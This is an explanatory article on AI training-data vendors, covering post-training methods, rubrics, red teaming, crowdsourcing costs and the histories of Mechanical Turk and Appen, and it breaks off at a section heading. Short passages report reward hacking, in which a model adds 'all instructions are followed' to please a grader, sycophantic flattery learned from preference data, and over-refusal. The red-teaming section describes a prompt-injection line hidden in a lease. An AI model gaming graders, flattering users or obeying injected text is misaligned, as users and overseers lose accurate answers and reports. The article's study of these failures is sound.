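# AI training-data vendors: who they are, where they came from and what they sell

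## What is a training-data vendor, and why do AI developers use one?

A training-data vendor is a company that sells AI developers data, tasks or evaluation work for training or testing their models. Most of what it sells starts as human work. A lawyer might write the answer a model should give to a question about a lease, or a group of consultants might invent a mining company's emails and forecasts to create a simulated office for training a model. The biggest customers are the frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody publishes good statistics on their spending. In The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), Dzieza and Field gathered rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put this spending above $10 billion for 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies.

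The people who do the work are mostly contractors, paid by the hour or the task. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, says it pays 30,000 of them more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with US data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

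### How a model is trained, and where bought data enters

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, including web pages, books and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming. Many developers add a middle stage of training on selected code, mathematics and scholarly writing. Vendors' experts play a small part in both stages because most of the text already exists.

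A model at this point can continue a text, but it is a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes the model useful and reliable, and most of the human data that developers buy is used for this. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), compares pre-training to reading through a library and post-training to an apprenticeship under a master. It argues that money is now going to data companies because post-training shows results quickly.

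The simplest thing to buy is a demonstration, a worked answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but from a much smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. Demonstrations are limited because someone has to be able to write a good answer and take the time to do it.

Judging is easier than writing, and that is the reason for preference comparisons. A contractor reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better. The lab then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score that agrees with these verdicts. The usual formula dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

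probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without anyone reading them, and the lab trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it gave ChatGPT its fluency.

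The signal is crude, however. Lambert, a researcher who has bought such data, notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the one beside it. Both answers may be wrong. Models trained this way also learn shortcuts. Telling users that they have made an excellent point is easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources, and it can score just as well.

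RLHF is one form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but the grader must be reliable and the task must be suitably difficult. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to learn from. Grading costs almost nothing for a chess game, which has a clear result, or for code, which can be run against tests. Because a legal brief has no such test, labs pay lawyers and other professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Labs also buy RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and be scored.

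It is unclear whether this works outside programming and mathematics. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that RL "wants one reward function" and copes badly with several conflicting values. A rubric with enough criteria might solve this problem, or it might hide the conflict in how the criteria are weighted. The labs are betting that rubrics will solve it, and much of the vendors' recent business comes from that bet.

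### One order, from the lab and back

An order usually starts when a research team finds a weakness in its model, such as poor reasoning about tax. Someone then has to turn that weakness into a task a stranger can work on, by specifying what to ask, what a good answer looks like, and who is qualified to judge it. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, an analyst's blog post that is better on workflow than on evidence, treats this as the most underestimated step, since a vague rubric produces noisy data even from excellent people.

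The lab then has to find a vendor with capacity, which is hard. Lambert compares it to getting hold of Nvidia's best chips, because vendors are short of skilled people and favour famous customers and those with large budgets. They do often discount the first batches to attract buyers. The buyer and vendor agree on a contract, then on a long document of instructions that sets out priorities and covers difficult cases. For work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the lab must book weeks ahead.

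A project manager at the vendor opens the project and fills it with contractors. Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), based on interviews with more than 30 workers, gives the clearest account of the contractors' experience. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, answered an advertisement from a firm named Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor. After an interview with an AI, she received a contract and joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts, the ideal answer to each prompt, and a detailed checklist defining that answer. A task took several hours and then went to reviewers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and Katya never learned whose model she was helping to train.

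The vendor sends work that passes review to the lab in batches. Lambert describes a typical order for preference comparisons as worth about $500,000 and delivered weekly over about six weeks. The lab uses the early weeks for calibration and discards much of what arrives. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. The answers that contractors compare should come from the lab's own recent models, because the lab wants to correct those models' particular tendencies and mistakes. The data therefore goes stale if the lab isn't ready to use it when it arrives. Demonstrations stay useful longer, since they don't depend on any one model's output. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of preference data never reaches a finished model, and treats this as a normal cost.

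Real chains can be longer. The Huxiu article describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the other 95% was padding. Deliveries can also fall short without subcontractors. According to Lambert, buyers have repeatedly had to threaten legal or financial action before a vendor delivered what the contract promised.

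### Why labs do not do all of this themselves

Despite those troubles, even a company as rich as OpenAI uses vendors instead of hiring the people itself, in large part because vendors are faster. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, needed 1,200 software engineers to produce coding data and turned to Mercor, at that time a small automated staffing agency, to find them. If a firm that specialised in organising data workers could not find that many engineers on its own, a research lab's personnel department would be unlikely to do better.

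Labs need a wide range of professions as much as they need large numbers of people. They want nuclear engineers and animal trainers, and Alex Ratner, who runs the vendor Snorkel AI, mentioned a request for woodworking. In October 2026 recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Vendors also help labs when companies won't share their data. A bank will not hand over its working files, but its former employees know how the work is done, and labs reach them through Mercor, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*.

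AI developers also use vendors because their demand for workers is uneven. A lab may need several thousand people one month and none the next. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos on a Mercor project for Meta when Mercor ended it in early November 2025, citing "scope changes". It had told them to expect work until the end of the year. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. If these people had been the lab's employees, the lab would have paid for the idle weeks or the dismissals. Because they are contractors, they bear most of that cost.

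Buying from a vendor also keeps the lab at a legal distance from a very large temporary workforce. Contractors sign with the vendor and report to its managers. The California lawsuits over unpaid wages that Dzieza and Field mention are against Scale and Surge AI, another large vendor, not the labs that used the data. It is hard to know how much this legal distance matters to labs. The secrecy about "the client" could be explained equally well by a wish for it or by a wish to keep rivals from learning what a model is bad at.

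That second worry is also the best argument for keeping the work in-house, since a vendor with several customers sees the weak points of all of them. Some labs may well bring their most sensitive projects in-house. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has moved the other way. Few companies have more user data, but over roughly 18 months it went from relying on its own traffic and in-house labelling to buying data on a large scale. According to another Huxiu article, *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), one reason is that public text is running out and training now needs records of how people do their work, which data on video views doesn't provide.

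### What labs have bought, from street scenes to simulated offices

The training-data trade is older than chatbots. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website opened in 2005 where thousands of people did tiny tasks for pennies, made possible the large sets of labelled pictures that showed the value of machine learning in the early 2010s. Developers of self-driving cars became the main customers from about 2016, when Scale AI started. They needed people to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones in millions of images, which required little more than patience. Scale built a platform for this work, Remotasks, where workers used partly automated software.

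ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shifted spending to ratings of chatbot answers. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* (2024), a post that connects Scale's growth with RLHF, quotes a Forbes report that Scale's annualised revenue (one recent month multiplied by twelve) rose from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023. As the answers improved, raters needed more expertise. For example, it takes medical training to tell good medical advice from advice that only sounds good.

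The request for 1,200 engineers in early 2024 marks the turn to specialists. Over the following year, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much RL could improve a model on tasks with checkable answers, and in 2025 labs began ordering expert rubrics in bulk to extend the method to finance, consulting and law. RL environments became a separate market the same year. Mechanize, which sells them, announced itself in April 2025 with the goal of "the full automation of all work". *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), also on Huxiu, reports that the same shift had reached China by November 2026. Buyers there had moved from labels to tasks, environments and automatic checkers, and had started to measure what they got for their money.

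The newer products have not replaced the older ones, and Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, says that labs still buy all of them. This fits a little awkwardly with the labs' own story, since a model with truly general abilities should not need new data for every profession. Yet spending was still rising in 2025, as Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noted that year. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains this by saying that what a model learns through RL carries over only to closely related tasks. Foody has an interest in that being true, but sales have so far supported his claim. Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into training data in 2025, had annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from it in 2026, before paying contractors, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*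 (2026).

### Where the vendors came from

Each change in demand drew in companies that already had something useful to offer, and today's vendors have five main origins. Scale AI, Surge AI and Invisible Technologies come from crowdsourcing and outsourcing, which split work into pieces and distribute it to large numbers of people. Mercor, Handshake, Turing and micro1 were recruiting companies that already had lists of candidates and ways of screening them. Labelbox and Snorkel AI made software for labelling data by hand or producing it partly by program. Mechanize and Fleet AI started with RL environments. Centaur AI is one of the specialists that keep to a single field, and gathers medical and scientific judgements, mostly for hospitals and device makers.

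Few vendors still sell only what they started with. Labelbox now runs a network of experts, and Snorkel runs a human-data service. Scale sells evaluations, which are tests that show a lab where its model is weak, in the hope that the lab will then buy the missing data from Scale. Mercor has its contractors role-play whole offices to produce documents for simulated companies, work that resembles what the environment builders do. A vendor's origin is therefore a better guide to its strengths than to what it sells now. Handshake can sell a lab much the same rubrics as Surge can, but it recruits the physicists who write them from the 20 million students and graduates who were already on its job site.

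## What kinds of human-made data do the vendors sell?

The vendors mainly sell demonstrations, preference comparisons, rubrics, adversarial prompts and recordings of people at work.

Suppose a lab wants its model to review leases. In one test case, a café owner has a five-year lease that began on 1 January 2026. She asks whether she can leave after two years, and mentions that she is a month behind on the rent. Clause 14 lets her end the lease on 31 December 2027 if the landlord receives written notice by 30 June 2027. Clause 31, many pages later, suspends that right while any rent is overdue. The correct advice is that she can't give notice until she has paid the missing month, and that the landlord must still receive the notice by 30 June.

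### Demonstrations

A demonstration file for this case contains the owner's question, the lease and a lawyer's worked answer. Demonstrations work well for teaching a model a habit it lacks, such as citing the clause behind each piece of advice.

Demonstrations are a poor purchase once the model can write a passable review. The lawyer's answer is one of many good ones, and imitation doesn't teach the model which departures from it matter. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, compared several training methods on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested the results on 1,000 others from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with doctors' grading criteria. The model trained on expert answers scored 20.4%, while the one trained by RL with doctor-written rubrics scored 34.8%. The test also uses rubrics, which probably favours the second method,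 but the gap is large.

### Preference comparisons

Here the file holds the question, two answers from the lab's own model and a lawyer's verdict on which is better. For example, the lawyer might prefer answer A, which is short and omits the deadline, but tells the owner that she can't use her right to leave while rent is overdue and that she should pay before giving notice. Answer B is longer and better organised. It gives the deadline and has a paragraph on rent arrears, but it tells her that she is free to give notice now.

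The lab uses such verdicts to train its reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the reward model at first scores B higher because of its polish, giving A 0.4 and B 1.2. A trails by 0.8, so the predicted chance that the lawyer prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 31%. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the lawyer's actual choice. The penalty is 1.17 here, and would have been 0.37 if the lawyer had chosen B. To reduce it, training raises A's score and lowers B's. If many similar verdicts move the scores to 1.5 and 0.1, the predicted chance that the lawyer prefers A rises to 80%.

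Because only the difference between the scores counts, comparisons are the wrong data to buy when both answers are likely to contain the same mistake. They also leave out the reason for the verdict. The lawyer chose A because of clause 31, but the reward model could fit that verdict just as well by scoring short answers higher. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a common failing and add that reward models need many comparisons. Comparisons make more sense for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a tactful tone.

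### Rubrics with reference answers

A rubric describes in writing what makes an answer good. The file usually contains the prompt, a reference answer and a list of weighted criteria, all written by someone who knows the field. During reinforcement learning, a grader, normally another language model, checks each of the model's attempts against each criterion. In the simplest scheme, an attempt's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

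A short rubric for the café lease might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that she cannot give notice while rent is overdue | 5 | met | not met |
| Gives 30 June 2027 as the deadline for notice | 3 | not met | met |
| Tells her to pay the arrears before sending the notice | 2 | met | not met |
| Uses plain English | 2 | met | met |
| Score | 12 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

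Answer A, the better one, scores higher on this rubric. But if the lawyer were in a hurry and worded the first criterion as "Discusses the right to leave and rent arrears", B would meet it too, despite getting the connection between them wrong. B's score would rise to 10/12, or 0.83, above A's 0.75. Training on the looser rubric would push the model towards well-organised reviews that wrongly tell tenants in arrears they can leave.

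One fix is to add a five-point penalty for telling her she can give notice now. In a common version of the scoring formula, an answer earns those five points by avoiding the fault. A then scores 14/17 (0.82) and B 10/17 (0.59), even if the badly worded criterion stays.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI tries to catch such faults before delivery. Surge's criterion writers read several model answers and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria. They then grade a reference answer by hand, check that the model grader agrees, and edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes. If the grader's verdict doesn't change too, the criterion needs rewording. The café criterion would fail this check, because changing "cannot" to "can" in answer A would not affect its score. Some problems are less predictable. One criterion,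 which told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, failed because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration.

Rubric writers interviewed for *Feeding the machine* said that spending ten hours or more on a single rubric is not unusual, and people in the industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 10,000 rubrics would take one person about 50 working years. Grading with rubrics is cheap by comparison. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps on about 320 prompts with expert criteria cost roughly $12 in grader fees.

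A lab doesn't need a rubric for anything a program can check. For example, a few lines of code can check whether the notice deadline is the right date. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining checkable answers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

A person may not need to write the rubric either. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics from expert reference answers, and training on these gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from the doctors' own rubrics. Without the reference answers, the figure fell to 32.0%, so most of the expert's contribution in that experiment was the answer. Mehta and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 27 points in favour of human rubrics, but this measures how accurately a fixed grader judges answers with each kind of rubric, not how well a model trained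 on them performs.

A lab might skip both purchases where plenty of expert writing already exists. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria by looking for what distinguishes expert texts from the model's current attempts. The method produced large gains on academic papers, stories and Wikipedia sections. But lawyers' advice to café owners is mostly private, so a lab would still need a source for it.

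### Evidence on training with rubrics

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of what a lab ordered from a vendor. Meta hired Surge to write prompts with complicated instructions, and kept only those where a model's last answer failed. Surge's people also wrote rubrics of up to 20 criteria and graded answers against them, giving a reason for each verdict. One answer, a list of hikes in the Ozarks, failed a criterion because its headings were bold but not italic or underlined.

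Meta used the rubrics and verdicts to train two helper models, one to write rubrics and one to grade answers. The rubric writer learned from thousands of expert examples. The grader's agreement with human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. Meta then trained its Llama 4 Maverick model on prompts written by Surge, using rubrics and grades from the helper models. The share of test prompts on which Maverick met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Early in the project, the model had learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which the grader wrongly rewarded. Meta stopped this by adding two criteria, one of them against such remarks.

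In an experiment reported by Mehta and colleagues, Surge used expert rubrics directly to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. On tasks held back for testing, the average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost the level of a model about 60 times larger that had not received this training. The result comes from a single training run by a company that sells rubrics. The model also gained 8.4 percentage points on Meta's test. Mehta and colleagues say that different people wrote the rubrics for that test, but Meta's paper names Surge as the vendor, so the test is a less independent check than they suggest. A gain of 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, a public test of long conversations, is better evidence that the training improved performance on other tasks.

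The two teams disagree about partial credit. Surge rewarded the fraction of criteria that a response met. Meta's final score was 53.6% with this method and 58.1% when it rewarded only perfect answers, although partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation. Difficulty may explain the difference. Llama already met every criterion on about half of Meta's test prompts, so it had perfect answers to learn from. A small model would rarely produce a perfect answer to a prompt with 19 criteria, the median in Surge's set.

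*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason for caution, and it carries extra weight because it comes from Scale AI, which sells rubrics. The researchers trained a model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, and had three frontier models regrade the answers. With the weak grader on medical questions, the share of criteria that the training grader newly counted as met but all three frontier models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The errors were split fairly evenly among three types: the grader accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim, as in the café example.

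A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, three models acting as referees preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. These rubrics came from an automated collection, so the result isn't direct evidence about what vendors sell. Still, in HealthBench, which doctors wrote, 76% of the weight also rewarded inclusion. It is much easier to list what a lease review should mention than to foresee every way it could mislead someone.

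Several groups are working on ways to fix faulty rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a way to repair them before training starts, and mentions another method that hides some criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broad ones, whereas vendors tend to sell lists of ever narrower criteria. If broad criteria prove harder to exploit, the number of criteria in an order will be a bad measure of its value.

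### Adversarial prompts

A lab also needs to test what happens when someone tries to misuse the lease reviewer, and vendors sell this testing as red teaming. Appen's *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models* lists it beside demonstrations and expert preference work. A useful file contains the attack, the model's reply, a label for the kind and seriousness of the harm, and the reply the model should have given. For example, a landlord might ask for a clause that drives out families with children without appearing to, or a lease might contain a line in tiny print instructing any AI to report that it found no problems.

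Inventing these attacks takes persistence and some mischief more than legal training, though a lawyer may have to decide whether the resulting clause is unlawful. The lab trains on some of the prompts and keeps others to test whether the fix worked. An old collection isn't worth buying if the current model already resists everything in it. A collection should also include harmless prompts that look like the harmful ones, such as a landlord's question about how to evict a non-paying tenant lawfully, because a model trained only on attacks may start refusing honest requests.

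### Recorded work sessions

All these files leave out how the lawyer reached the answer. A recording of her work might show her reading clause 14, searching the lease for "arrears", finding clause 31, checking the rent account and then drafting an email. The recording is an ordered log of her actions, with the documents as they stood at each step. A lab can train a model to imitate the steps or use the log as raw material for an RL environment.

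Some recordings are made by contractors who do a task in order to record it, while others are by-products of real business. Mercor's *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI* offers to pay companies for their messages, document edits, meeting transcripts and code, typically within two to four weeks of a signed agreement. Mercor says it masks more than 60 types of sensitive identifier and that the result falls outside most personal-data rules. Companies can face obstacles besides privacy law, though, such as a law firm's duty of confidentiality to its clients. Mercor has also looked for startup executives who can authorise access to a large working codebase, and told TechCrunch in 2025 that a few had accepted.

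Recordings of people working are the wrong thing to buy when only the result matters, because they include unnecessary steps and bad habits along with skill. A model that can search a whole lease in a second gains little from copying how a person scrolls through it.

### Custom or off the shelf, by the hour or by the dataset

A lab can order any of these products made to its own specification, or license a finished set. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises more than 50,000 ready tasks. One collection, APEX Agents, has 2,620 tasks in simulated offices, 530 of them in law. Mercor promises samples the same day and contrasts this with a "6-month wait" for custom work. Mercor is selling the finished sets, however, and its figure for custom work is much longer than the six-week schedule that Lambert describes for preference data. Finished data may also need work before training. *AI Training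 Data* (Urs, 2026), a post for the vendor iMerit, lists filtering, removal of duplicates and expert checks among the steps.

The main drawback of buying finished data is that the buyer has less control over it. Meta could insist on prompts that defeated a model because Surge was writing them to order. The buyer of a finished set has to run its own model on the samples and hope that enough tasks are neither too easy nor impossible for it. Competitors may also have the same tasks, because the buyer gets only a licence and the vendor can sell them again unless the buyer pays for exclusivity. Mercor, for example, advertises that the world's top labs use its datasets.

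Custom work is hardest to avoid when the standard for the work is specific to one customer. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, separates knowing how a task gets done from knowing how a particular company does it. A ready-made set of lease reviews can teach a model how to review a lease, but not which risks a particular property company is willing to accept. Mercor also sells a mix of ready-made and custom data, in which a customer licenses an existing set and pays for an extension in its own field.

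A lab buying custom work also has to choose between paying for hours and paying for accepted files. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on 4 December 2026 the typical advertised rate for US residents in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge. If a lab wants 1,000 lease rubrics that take ten hours each, the lawyers' pay would therefore come to between $240,000 and $3 million, before the vendor's share. A lab that buys hours can change the instructions and see different work the next day. It normally owns what the lawyers produce, but it also pays for rubrics that turn out to be useless.

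If the lab pays per accepted rubric instead, the vendor bears the cost of redoing bad ones. Changing the specification halfway then means renegotiating, and the lab sees less of who did the work and how. The vendor also earns more per rubric when its lawyers spend less time on it, so the lab has to define an acceptable rubric precisely before work begins. Some vendors have moved towards selling the finished product. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that Snorkel AI switched in 2025 from selling software that helps customers make training data to selling ready-to-use datasets. Snorkel also revises its rubrics after delivery, using cases where two reviewers gave the same answer different scores.

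## How do the crowdsourcing and outsourcing companies work?

Crowdsourcing and outsourcing companies are set up to do huge, tedious jobs that can be split among many people, such as finding the pedestrians in 100,000 street photographs.

### Small tasks, repeated

The customer supplies the photographs and the instructions. *Scale AI*, a profile by Sawhney, Maini and Schultz published by the investment firm Contrary, describes the process at Scale. The customer first defines the labels, for example a box around each cat with a note of whether the cat is asleep. Scale's workers then label a small trial batch, and the customer compares the results with what it wanted and rewrites any unclear instructions. Scale releases the full batch only after these steps, with test items mixed in to measure each worker's accuracy.

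One person's answer to a five-cent question isn't very reliable, so vendors often ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose the question is whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and each worker is right 80% of the time. The majority of three workers is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

At 5 cents an answer, 100,000 photographs would give these results:

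| Workers per photograph | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10,400 | $15,000 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5,800 | $25,000 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 3,300 | $35,000 |

The first extra $10,000 removes errors at about $1 each, the next $10,000 at a little over $2 each, and the $10,000 after that at about $4 each. It is cheaper to ask two people and bring in a third only when they disagree. With these numbers, the first two disagree on 32% of the photographs, so a three-person vote costs $11,600 instead of $15,000. Accuracy stays at 89.6%, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree.

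Vendors have a reviewer correct written sentences instead of putting them to a vote, because two people rarely write the same sentence. Suppose a reviewer earns 10 cents an item, catches three-quarters of the mistakes and adds none, though few reviewers may be that good. Accuracy then rises from 80% to 95% for a total of 15 cents an item, which is better than three votes at the same price.

Voting also depends on workers making unrelated mistakes. Contrary Research's profile of Surge AI describes a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion. In 2022 Surge had people who knew American internet culture check the labels, and they judged 30% badly wrong. The original workers had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge had an interest in finding errors, but this one is hard to dispute. If workers must choose between sincere and sarcastic, and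 only 40% of them would recognise the sarcasm, a majority vote of three workers is right 35% of the time and a vote of five 32%, so the customer pays for more workers and gets a less reliable label.

### The open crowd and the end of Mechanical Turk

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers did nearly all the managing. They posted tasks with a price, and workers chose among them. Amazon advertised that the research institute AI2 had used the site to build datasets of common-sense knowledge. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing* that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one point. Kauffman relied on the site for full-time work and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a workers' group.

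IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that workers appeared to customers as numbers without names, and that one put the average fee at 20 cents a task. The customer approved or rejected each result. If the customer did nothing for 30 days, the site approved it automatically, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Kauffman lists mass rejections of finished work and faulty software that suspended accounts among the problems workers faced.

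In return for low prices, buyers had to do a lot themselves, including writing instructions, arranging for tasks to be repeated and weeding out cheats. In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as a labelling tool for AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). By then, though, developers could pay Appen or Scale to manage the labelling as well as do it.

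Chatbots made the buyer's job even harder. *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (Сизов, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis estimating that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to do their tasks. The analysis covered a single summarising task, so the share may have been lower on other work. Chatbot use is still a serious problem for buyers who rely on voting, because they pay several workers for independent answers and don't get them if the workers paste the question into the same chatbot.

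Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing ones they could carry on as usual. Less than a month later it announced that the site would close, which it did on 30 September. Amazon gave no specific reason. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI now does some of the simple tasks the site was built for, which is probably most of the explanation. However, a Reddit user quoted by Сизов thought that bots and fraud had killed the site years earlier.

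### Managed crowds and outsourcing centres

The workers in a managed crowd are also scattered contractors, but the vendor recruits them, assigns the work and is responsible for the result. Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996, says it has more than a million contractors who speak over 500 languages. In the first half of 2026, it spent 45 cents of each dollar of revenue on this crowd and 18 cents on employees who worked on customers' projects (Appen, 2026). The other 37 cents was left for all other costs, including software, sales and offices, and the company made a small loss. Spending on project employees had risen 66% in a year, while spending on the crowd had risen only 6%, so Appen is starting to look more like an outsourcing firm.

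Toloka began inside the Russian search company Yandex, which needed people to rate search results. Prolific started in Oxford in 2014 and found volunteers for academic surveys and experiments. Its customers can choose participants by characteristics such as age, nationality or first language. AI developers use it to learn what ordinary people think of a model's answers.

Repetition has a different purpose in this kind of work because there is no correct answer. Suppose 60% of 400 people find one reply friendlier than another. If the 400 are a fair sample, the developer can expect 55% to 65% of the wider population to agree. The developer also learns that a large minority prefers the other reply, which it would miss if it recorded only the majority's choice.

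An outsourcing centre uses regular staff instead of a crowd. The same people work on one project for months under a supervisor, and the customer usually pays for a team rather than for each answer. Workers have time to learn complicated instructions, and the vendor can keep sensitive files on its own computers. Sama employs such teams in East Africa and iMerit in India. In late 2021 Sama's staff in Kenya began labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, which needed the labels to train a filter. A responsible buyer would be unlikely to post such work on an open website. But a centre has to pay its staff even when it has no orders, so it needs long, steady contracts.

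Some companies combine the two approaches. TELUS Digital, the outsourcing arm of a Canadian telephone company, also runs a large crowd of workers that it acquired when it bought Lionbridge's AI business. The Australian Shareholders' Association's *2022 Appen AGM Report* (2023) describes Lionbridge as a key competitor of Appen. Invisible Technologies started by doing routine office work for other companies and now sells training data to customers including OpenAI, according to Contrary Research.

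### Appen's rise and fall

Appen's revenue grew by 40% a year between 2016 and 2021. Appen (2022) cited this growth to shareholders when TELUS proposed a takeover, which never happened. Much of Appen's work was judging how well search results and advertisements matched what people were looking for, and a handful of American technology companies bought most of it. In its annual report for 2020, Appen reported 931 million relevance judgements and A$599.9 million in revenue. Its shares traded above A$30 that year, according to The Sentiment (2024).

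Appen's revenue began to decline in the first half of 2021, when it fell 2%. Appen (2021) attributed this to big customers moving resources to projects unrelated to advertising. A year later its chief executive, Mark Brayan, blamed weak demand for digital advertising and lower spending by major customers in Appen's *Update on 1H 22 results and FY2022 outlook* (2022). Revenue for 2022 fell 13% to $388.5 million, and Appen lost $239 million, including $204 million from writing down a division meant to bring in other kinds of customers.

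On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen had no warning, according to its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). Google had paid Appen $82.8 million in 2023, about 30% of Appen's revenue. Business News Australia's *Appen shares slump 41 per cent after Google terminates 83m contract* (2024) reported that the shares fell 41% to around 40 Australian cents.

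The contract was less profitable than its size suggests. Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) puts the contract's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the crowd, at 26%, while the company's overall margin in 2024 was 39%. The contract had still contributed more than $21 million a year towards Appen's other costs.

Appen's *Environment, social, and governance* page calls dependence on a few customers a material risk, but adds that each of them has several separate projects with the company. This did not protect Appen when Google ended all of its projects with the company at once.

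Appen's revenue fell from $388.5 million in 2022 to $234.3 million in 2024, even though spending on chatbot data grew rapidly in those years. Labs wanted people who could write and judge chatbot answers, and they gave much of that work to newer companies.

Appen has since found a new market in China. Its business there grew 75% in 2025, according to Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026), partly because it helped Chinese technology companies expand abroad, for which a crowd that speaks hundreds of languages is useful. In the first half of 2026, revenue from China rose 80% from a year earlier to $76.2 million, while revenue from the rest of the world fell 27% to $43.7 million. Appen's five largest customers still provided 68% of its revenue, so another decision like Google's could do similar damage.

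### Scale AI and the move to chatbot data

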